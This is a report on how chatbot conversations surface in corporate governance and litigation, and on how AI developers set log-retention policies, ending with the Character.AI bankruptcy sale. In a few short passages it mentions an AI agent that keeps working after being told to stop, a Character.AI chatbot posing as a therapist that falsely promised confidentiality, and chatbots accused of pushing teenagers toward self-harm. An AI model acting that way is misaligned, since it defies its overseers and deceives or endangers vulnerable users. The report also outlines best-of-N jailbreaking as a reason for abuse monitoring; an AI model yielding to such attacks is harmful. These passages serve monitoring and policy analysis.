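She could also try to treat the answer as a company record. In *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), Goodwin doubts this would work for raw chatbot output, because the company's internal controls do not cover it. Directors can question an officer or an outside expert, who also has professional duties and a reputation to lose. Goodwin advises directors to test a chatbot's answer and treat it as one source among several.

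If the finance chief uses a chatbot to analyse a merger, checks the figures and presents a report to the board, the directors are relying on an officer, which section 141(e) plainly allows. They should still ask how he prepared the report. A speaker on the law firm Akin's podcast *AI in the Boardroom and Courtroom* warns that the quality and traceability of AI-generated analysis may matter if someone later challenges the deal.

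A director who falls outside section 141(e) loses an extra defence, but that does not make her liable. She can still rely on the business judgment rule, and a chatbot's answer can be part of how she informed herself.

### What stockholders can inspect before suing

Stockholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect a Delaware company's records before they sue. The records can give them specific facts to plead, and judges dismiss many complaints that lack such facts. Since a 2025 amendment, section 220 of the Delaware Code has limited these inspections to a closed list that includes the charter, board minutes, annual financial statements and materials given to the board in connection with its actions. The list would cover a chatbot's analysis if someone put it in the papers for a board vote, but it does not cover a director's private chat.

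The court can order more only in limited circumstances. If a company has no board minutes, for instance, the stockholder can ask for their "functional equivalent", which might well include an AI transcript of the meeting. For other records, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary and essential.

That standard is demanding, but stockholders can meet it. A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* describes a case in which the company defaulted. The Delaware Court of Chancery took the stockholder's properly pleaded facts as true and awarded him nearly all the records he wanted. In *Mu v. GenScript*, where the company contested the case, the court refused in its *Final Post-Trial Order* to give the stockholder any records beyond those the company had already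 produced.

The amendment probably changed less for chats than it might seem. Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) notes that stockholders already obtained informal material such as emails only in exceptional cases under the old law. Section 220 does not limit ordinary discovery, so a stockholder whose lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss can request a director's chats like any other litigant. Employees and business partners who sue can also request chats in discovery without relying on section 220.

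### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chief executive is thinking of ending a contract with a distributor. All the numbers here are invented:

- The chatbot's advice is worth $40,000 to the company.
- There is a 5% chance that the distributor will sue.
- If it does, there is a 40% chance that the company will have to hand over the chat.
- If the company hands it over, there is a 25% chance that the chat will add $2 million to the settlement.
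- A law firm could give equally good advice for $30,000, with no risk of exposure.

The expected cost of exposure is 5% × 40% × 25% × $2 million, or $10,000. The chatbot's net value is therefore $30,000, compared with $10,000 for the law firm. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected cost of exposure | Chatbot's net value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $30,000 | Chatbot |
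| The company is certain to have to hand over the chat if the distributor sues | $25,000 | $15,000 | Chatbot |
| The prompts suggest a bad motive, so the chance of harm is 80% | $32,000 | $8,000 | Law firm, narrowly |
| The distributor has threatened to sue, so the chance of a lawsuit is 50% | $100,000 | −$60,000 | Law firm |
| A damaging chat would add $20 million | $100,000 | −$60,000 | Law firm |

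The choice between a chatbot and a law firm depends here on the chance of a lawsuit, not on whether the chat is discoverable, the question lawyers and judges have argued about most. The law firm becomes the better choice when the chance of a lawsuit rises above 15%. If the company could not afford a law firm, the chatbot would still be better than no advice until the chance reached 20%. In a very large deal, the possible harm from using the chatbot can outweigh the benefit even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

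The chance of a lawsuit and the chance of harm also tend to rise together. An executive is most likely to ask a chatbot how to get out of a contract when the other side is already angry, and those prompts look worst later. With a 50% chance of a lawsuit and an 80% chance of harm, the expected cost is $320,000.

The example leaves out the chance that the log helps. If the distributor sues, there might be a 15% chance that offering the log as evidence would save the company $1 million. That would be worth $7,500 and offset most of the $10,000.

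If the chat shows that the company broke its promise in order to avoid a payment, part of the extra $2 million is money it owed anyway, not an ordinary business cost. An executive who avoids the chatbot for that reason is reducing the chance of being caught, and the company would do better to keep the promise.

### Whether exposure deters people from asking

If executives act on these risks, they will probably ask chatbots fewer sensitive questions as they learn that courts can read the answers. The closest evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much of people's online activity the US government could see.

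*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. Monthly views immediately fell by about 995,000, or more than 30%. Two wars in Gaza had caused large spikes in views of the article on Hamas. Without those spikes, the drop was just under 25%, and views that had been rising by about 41,000 a month began falling by about 26,000 a month.

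The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney counted only views from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the long decline but not the sudden drop. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint, which suggests that many of them would have kept reading.

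In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and found a smaller effect. The Signpost reports it as a 5% fall in searches for sensitive terms.

Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* seems to conflict with Penney's findings. Preibusch found that Americans' interest in privacy rose only briefly. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose 23% but returned to their earlier level by the second week, and few people started using tools that hide their online activity. But Preibusch measured whether people tried to protect themselves, while Penney measured whether they avoided certain topics. People could easily have stopped reading about dirty bombs without adopting privacy tools.

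These studies make it plausible that exposure deters some questions, but their percentages do not transfer to executives. The effect could be smaller for executives because they lose useful advice if they stop asking, while a curious reader loses little by skipping an article on dirty bombs. Many executives have also probably never heard of *Heppner*, whereas the Snowden story was front-page news. But the effect could also be larger, because a prompt reveals much more than a page view and the person who might read it is a known opponent with a reason to use it.

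No published study appears to have measured whether people changed what they asked chatbots after *Heppner* or *Krafton*. Directors' use of AI has increased, so the rulings did not stop general adoption, but directors may be summarising more reports while asking fewer questions about lawsuits.

Surveys of the public mostly measure what people know or say they would do. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *A New Survey Highlights Risks of Using AI for Legal Advice* (2025) reports that the law firm Kolmogorov Law polled 1,000 chatbot users in October 2025 and found that half did not know that courts could obtain their conversations. KEYT reports that 51% would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they knew. That finding favors the law firm's business, and respondents could say this without having to pay a lawyer. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users)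 tell chatbots* (2026) found that only 25% of people knew that the government could subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, but if its figure is roughly right, most people cannot yet be avoiding chatbots because of the risk of a subpoena.

A company could get better evidence by comparing how often employees asked chatbots about legal risks on its business accounts before and after it warned them. It would also have to find out whether they had switched to personal accounts, because a switch would look like deterrence in the company's data.

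### Law firms' advice and company policies

Law firms have responded to the rulings with cautious advice. McGuireWoods (2026) warns executives that using AI to think through legal exposure may create documents that are not privileged. In *Are AI Legal Chats by Non-Lawyer Officers and Directors Discoverable?*, Weinstein, Richter and Epstein (2026) go further and suggest that companies consider having lawyers direct any use of AI for legal advice, and barring all employees except in-house lawyers from asking AI for such advice on the company's behalf.

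These firms sell the legal advice they recommend in place of a chatbot. They also have a reason to be too cautious, because a client may blame its lawyers for a damaging chat but will rarely notice the good advice it missed by not asking a chatbot. Their description of the law may still be accurate, and a company can follow much of their advice by consulting its in-house lawyer, who doesn't charge by the hour. Goodwin also acknowledges that AI can help directors question management's assumptions.

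The advice is weakest where it ignores how people behave. A manager forbidden to ask the company's chatbot whether a dismissal is lawful might call the legal department, but he might instead ask ChatGPT on his phone, which would leave the company with a worse record and less control over it. Even if every question went through a lawyer, not every answer would be privileged.

Some of the warnings also overstate what happened in *Krafton*. Weinstein and colleagues write that ChatGPT advised the chief executive to create pressure by firing the studio's leaders for cause. The advice quoted in the court's opinion does not include that.

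Many boards have no rules on directors' use of AI. In the Corporate Board Member survey, 54% of directors said their company had no guidance on this, and only 6% reported a formal policy for the board. Deloitte found in July 2026 that 51% of respondents had no such policy or guidance, and that only 21% had any on legal, disclosure or recordkeeping questions. Most respondents were not sure whether their directors used these tools, according to *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026).

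Goodwin recommends that boards use only business tools that the company controls, and that they delete chats on a fixed schedule that stops automatically when a litigation hold begins. Deleting chats on a schedule is easier to defend than deleting them after bad news. Goodwin advises against keeping a word-for-word AI transcript alongside the approved minutes, because an opponent could use any difference to argue that someone had sanitised the minutes. Directors may also speak less freely if they know a machine is recording every word.

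A policy should also tell people when to stop using the chatbot and call a lawyer. Listing specific events would be clearer than saying "Do not seek legal advice from AI", because many business questions have a legal side that employees may not recognise. The list could include a letter threatening a lawsuit, a subpoena, or a plan to dismiss someone who has recently made a complaint. The last of these would have applied to the engineer's manager before he opened the chatbot on February 28. If he had called the company's lawyer instead, he might have heard the same warning about retaliation in a conversation that was probably privileged, and the lawyer could have asked why he wanted to dismiss her.

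## Setting a logging policy as an AI developer

The developer of a chatbot decides how much of a conversation will still exist when a lawyer asks for it. The developer may be a provider like OpenAI or a smaller company that builds a service on a provider's model. Most users want to keep their chat history, so the hard choice is usually how long to keep the copies that the developer holds for its own purposes. The best policy is probably to delete those copies after a few weeks, except for the few chats that point to serious harm, which should be kept longer. Lawsuits give developers reasons to keep more as well as reasons to keep less, and there is little sign that they have led the large providers to keep less.

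### What four providers keep

The first table covers consumer accounts and draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and a question-and-answer page from Microsoft. For undated terms, both tables give a month in which the terms were in effect, if known.

| Kind of chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
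|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 18 months by default |
| Deleted | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | No general period given; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it | No period given |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | No period given; not used for training | 72 hours | Not mentioned |
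| Used for training | No separate period | Up to 5 years without identifying details, if the user allows training | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it | No separate period; users can opt out of training |
| Flagged for abuse | Longer if security requires it | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 | Longer if security or abuse prevention requires it | No period given; users cannot opt out of human review |
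| Date of terms | OpenAI, undated | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, June 29 and August 10, 2026 | Microsoft, August 2026 |

Data from a chat can remain after the user deletes it. If one of Google's reviewers has read a Gemini chat, Google keeps its copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. If a ChatGPT user uploads a personnel file and later deletes the chat, the file may remain in a separate library.

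OpenAI also tells users that neither they nor its support staff can restore a deleted chat. If the engineer's employer had asked support to recover her manager's deleted chat, the request would probably have failed, although OpenAI might still have had a copy.

Business customers make more of these decisions themselves. Some use the chatbot directly, and others use an API, which lets their own software send prompts to the model. The second table adds terms from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, and from the business pages of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

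| Service | Ordinary retention | Zero or reduced retention | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | The customer sets the period | Depends on the customer's settings | OpenAI, January 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Approved customers can get zero data retention, with exceptions | OpenAI, November 2026 |
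| Claude for Work and Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; text for up to 2 years if flagged | Incognito chats last up to 30 days unless flagged | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days; text for up to 2 years if flagged | By agreement, but Anthropic keeps chats with its most capable models for 30 days | Anthropic, June 2026; Anthropic, from June 9, 2026 |
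| Gemini app for organisations | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36 | Up to 72 hours if the administrator turns history off | Google, October 6, 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The customer's retention policy sets the period | A policy of deleting after one day can take 16 days to work | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Models on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Stores some prompts and answers for human review; no period given | Approved customers can turn this storage off | Microsoft, October 3, 2025 |

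Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, told a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Azure's retention period was up to 30 days.

A zero data retention arrangement does not prevent all data storage. At OpenAI, some API features still store data for customers with the arrangement, and the company keeps any image its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. The arrangement also covers only the provider's copy. A developer that builds a chatbot on the API may save every conversation in its own database, and an employer can use Microsoft's compliance tools to capture what staff type into ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek.

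### Why keep logs at all

Providers often justify keeping logs as necessary to detect abuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Each looks like a single failed attempt, so software that deletes every prompt immediately will miss the pattern. Similarly, Anthropic says its systems may recognise espionage and data extortion only by comparing many requests.

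Logs are also useful for research. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop, a problem visible only over the course of a task. Microsoft lets outside researchers review Copilot conversations to study how people look for extremist content. Google's reviewers rate Gemini's answers and write better ones, which the company uses to improve its models.

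After a complaint, the log may be the only reliable record of what the chatbot wrote. The developer may need it to fix a fault, answer a regulator or defend itself in court.

The simplest argument for deletion is that nobody can steal, misuse or subpoena a chat that no longer exists. Chats often contain medical details and family quarrels, and in the copyright case OpenAI had to remove identifying details from 20 million of them before handing them over. European data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The possibility of a future lawsuit would be a weak reason to keep everyone's chats for ten years.

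These purposes do not all need the same record. Someone looking for an attack needs the text for several weeks and may also need to know which account sent it. A team that trains a model may want the text for years but rarely needs to know who wrote it. A developer who keeps a single complete log for all of these purposes will keep names for as long as the training team wants the text.

### Log-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

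In the United States, a duty to keep chats usually arises from a particular dispute, while the EU's AI Act creates a standing duty to keep logs, but only for high-risk systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically under Article 12. Article 19 requires the developer to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system at work. Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change the period.

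A tool sold to help employers decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss is generally high-risk, but a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a manager asks it about a dismissal. If the developer of a high-risk tool uses a provider's API with zero data retention, the developer must keep the required logs itself.

The Act refers to events, which need not mean the full text of every conversation. For a hiring tool, a record of each candidate's score, the date and the model version might be enough, as long as it helps people spot risks and monitor how the system works.

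These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second. A developer should check whether the postponement has taken effect before relying on either set of dates.

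The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must document and report serious incidents, which will be difficult without some logs, but the Act sets no minimum period for keeping users' chats.

### Five ways to keep less

Suppose that over three weeks a man uses temporary chats to ask a chatbot about his former workplace. He asks when the building opens, how its alarm works and how to find out which car someone drives. No question is worrying on its own. On day 21 he attacks his former manager, who survives and sues the developer.

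The simplest way to keep less is to delete chats sooner. The system records when each chat ended, deletes the text after a set retention period and lets the backups expire soon afterwards. With a 30-day period, monitoring software could compare all the man's questions on day 20, and if the developer heard about the attack on day 22, it could still save every chat. With a 72-hour period, the software could never compare more than three days of questions, and the developer could save only the chats from the last few days. A court can obtain whatever still exists when the duty to preserve begins, and it can order the developer to stop deleting chats, as one court ordered OpenAI to do.

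A developer can also separate identity from content by replacing the account name with a random code and keeping the list that links codes to accounts in another system, which few employees can open. Google similarly disconnects chats from users' accounts before outside contractors review them. While the list exists, a court can order the developer to produce both the chats and the list. If the developer has destroyed the list, the manager's lawyers can get only chats without names, although the details may still identify the man.

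How much this weakens monitoring depends on the codes. If the man's code changes every week, the software treats his chats as odd questions from three people instead of one person with a plan. Without the list, the developer also cannot close his account or tell the police whose it is. Separating chats from accounts can also make deletion harder, because the developer may be unable to find the chats a user asks it to delete. OpenAI's 30-day deletion period does not apply to chats it has already de-identified and disconnected from the account.

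Keeping only safety flags removes much more. A program reads each message as it arrives, records a category and a severity, and discards the text. The manager's lawyers would get a list of dates and labels, which might prove that the developer had a warning but would not show whether the chatbot encouraged or discouraged the attack. In this example there may be no flags, since each question looked harmless. Without the text, nobody could later correct the program's mistakes or run a better program on the old chats. Anthropic's terms can eventually lead to the same situation, because the company may keep a flagged chat's scores for five years longer than its text.

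A developer can store chats without being able to read them by encrypting each one with a key that only the customer has. The prompt must still be readable while the model processes it, so encryption mainly protects the stored copy. A court could make the developer hand over the encrypted file, the account data and the dates, but lawyers who want the text would have to get the key from the customer. In a civil case, a judge can order a company to unlock its own records. US courts disagree about when they can make a criminal suspect give up a password.

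Customer-held keys therefore suit companies better than consumer accounts, where an attacker could destroy the key or refuse to share it. The developer's staff also could not read the chats to investigate a suspicious pattern. Customers should check what a provider means by customer-held keys. Anthropic, for example, offers "customer-managed encryption keys" to some organisations but also lets approved staff review flagged chats, so a customer should ask whether its key would block that review.

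Sealed hardware, or confidential computing, can restore some of the monitoring that encryption removes. It works roughly like this:

1. The processor encrypts part of its memory, so the people who run the computer cannot read what is in it.
2. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the program running there.
3. The customer's system checks that the fingerprint matches a program it has approved, then releases the key.
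4. The program decrypts the chats inside the sealed memory and looks for patterns across them.
5. It sends the developer only a label, such as "possible planning of violence, high severity".

The developer could then learn that the man's questions formed a pattern without any employee reading them. But the program would look only for dangers its designers had thought of, and staff could not read the chats to check whether a label was right. A court could obtain the labels and the program's code. It might also order the developer to install a version that releases the text, but that version would have a different fingerprint, so the customer's system could withhold the key. No court appears to have ruled on such an order for a chatbot.

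Legitimate software updates cause a related problem, because each one has a new fingerprint that someone must approve. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

OpenAI is trying out a version of these ideas called Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on August 19, 2026. The chats stay on the customer's systems or in OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer controls. Software automatically compares related chats and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any suspected problem. The customer receives the full alert and can share the chats if it wants to appeal. This works well if the misuse comes from one dishonest employee at a bank, for example, but badly if it comes from the customer itself.

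OpenAI's November terms also let it withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. Under one arrangement, it then stores their chats in encrypted form and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law", a condition that a court order could presumably meet. Under another, which OpenAI may use to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff can read chats that its software flags. A small developer that promises its own users zero retention might therefore be unable to keep that promise with the newest model.

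### Logs in lawsuits against the developer

In an injury suit, the log may be the main evidence against the developer. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, settled several suits in early 2026 that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. Families in such cases need to prove what the chatbot wrote.

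If the developer deletes chats after 30 days, a family may learn about them too late. For example, a parent might discover the app on a child's phone two months after the child's death. If the developer had no reason to expect a lawsuit before it deleted the chats, the court may be unable to penalize it, and the family could be left with only a few screenshots as evidence.

Deleting logs can also hurt the developer. For example, a developer that has deleted ten earlier answers urging a user to call a crisis line cannot use them to put a damaging screenshot in context.

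Flagged chats are the hardest to justify deleting quickly, because a developer that reviews a chat, recognises a danger and acts on it should expect questions about that decision later. If OpenAI had deleted every chat after 30 days, including those that led it to ban the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, nobody could now check whether it should have called the police.

A developer that shortens its retention period just after several families have sued may have to explain the timing. The plaintiffs could argue that the developer expected more claims and wanted the evidence deleted. The developer would have a good answer if a privacy review had recommended the shorter period the year before.

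### Whether lawsuits have led providers to keep less

In theory, litigation should encourage developers to delete logs. Reviewing and producing them is expensive, and a plaintiff cannot quote a deleted chat. Google set a precedent outside AI when it changed how it stored phone location data and could then no longer answer geofence warrants.

Most public changes to logging policies since 2025 have been toward keeping chats longer. Anthropic asked consumers to choose by September 28, 2025 whether it could train on their chats, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed, according to *Anthropic Privacy Update*. In June 2026 it began keeping business customers' chats with its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic said it made these changes for product improvement and safety.

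Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's logging requirement with OpenAI's attempt to keep zero retention for business customers. OpenAI's choice is the best evidence of pressure to store less, but the company attributed it to customers' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. OpenAI did not mention subpoenas, though those customers may well worry about them too.

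Consumers have gained little from this competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the new system does not cover ordinary ChatGPT plans. During the dispute over the preservation order, the largest over chat logs so far, OpenAI told users that it normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and the period is still 30 days.

This evidence could miss companies that delete logs to avoid lawsuits. Such a company would be unlikely to announce it, and because public terms usually set a maximum retention period, it could delete its internal copies earlier without changing the terms. The safest conclusion is that safety monitoring and training have had a more visible effect on retention than litigation has.

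### The Character.AI sale

A developer's privacy promises may not hold if the developer goes out of business. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and began looking for buyers for its business, including its users' chats.

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the treatment of Character.AI's user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported in early November that the company's draft contract included none of them. On November 14, Character.AI chose a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bid for the platform. The judge later made Character.AI disclose that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid.

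The signed contract went further than the draft. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes a clause that required a court order to approve the transfer of chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order also had to protect the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments after that.

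Later in November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. It also included IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores Character.AI had given to flagged users. Even a developer that keeps only safety flags can therefore hold sensitive data that could be sold.

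The attorneys general argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell personal data and that state law barred the sale. Its chatbots had sometimes promised even more privacy. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes one that posed as a therapist during tests by consumer groups and wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how Character.AI had built its models and whether the company had any right to the data it had used.

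The auction went ahead on December 1, and the company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. User data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and associated data will not. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a "data buyer", since the new owner plans to keep the service running. As of December 5, the court had not approved the deal, but it has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. The company expects to close the sale around the end of the month.

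Excluding minors' accounts only partly answers the most serious objection. The attorneys general also objected to selling adults' sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors. A 19-year-old's account may contain conversations from when she was 16, and some children will have registered with a false age. The company says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards, but its announcement mentions no binding limit on how the buyer may use or resell the chats.

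The excluded chats are also potential evidence. If Character.AI deletes them, it protects the children's privacy but may destroy the best proof of what its chatbots wrote to them. If it keeps them, someone has to store them securely and pay for it after the company has sold its platform. The announcement leaves that question open. The court could solve this by appointing an independent custodian who could release a child's chats only to the family or under a court order.

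### A policy for a small developer

A company with a few employees and one consumer chatbot can keep separate copies of its logs for separate purposes, even though it can't build sealed hardware. The retention periods below are examples, not legal requirements.

| Copy | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saved history | Until the user deletes it, or a year after the last login | Users want it, but they also forget old accounts |
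| Text for abuse monitoring | 30 days | Software can compare several weeks of requests |
| Chats in which a reviewer confirms a serious danger | Two years | Someone may question the developer's response long afterwards |
| Model versions and system instructions | Two years | They help explain a surviving chat and contain little personal data |
| Chats under a litigation hold | Until a lawyer releases them | A court may ask for them |

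The deadline for a personal injury suit in California is usually two years, but for children that period generally doesn't run until they turn 18. A developer could keep every flagged child's chats until then, but that would mean storing some very private conversations for a decade. Limiting the two-year copy to dangers that a person has confirmed will lose some evidence, but it is probably the right choice for a service with many young users.

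The developer should also make sure it can stop deletion for one account without stopping it for everyone, and test this before a lawyer first asks it to preserve chats. If its system can't do that, a judge may have to choose between letting one user's chats be deleted and ordering the developer to keep everyone's.
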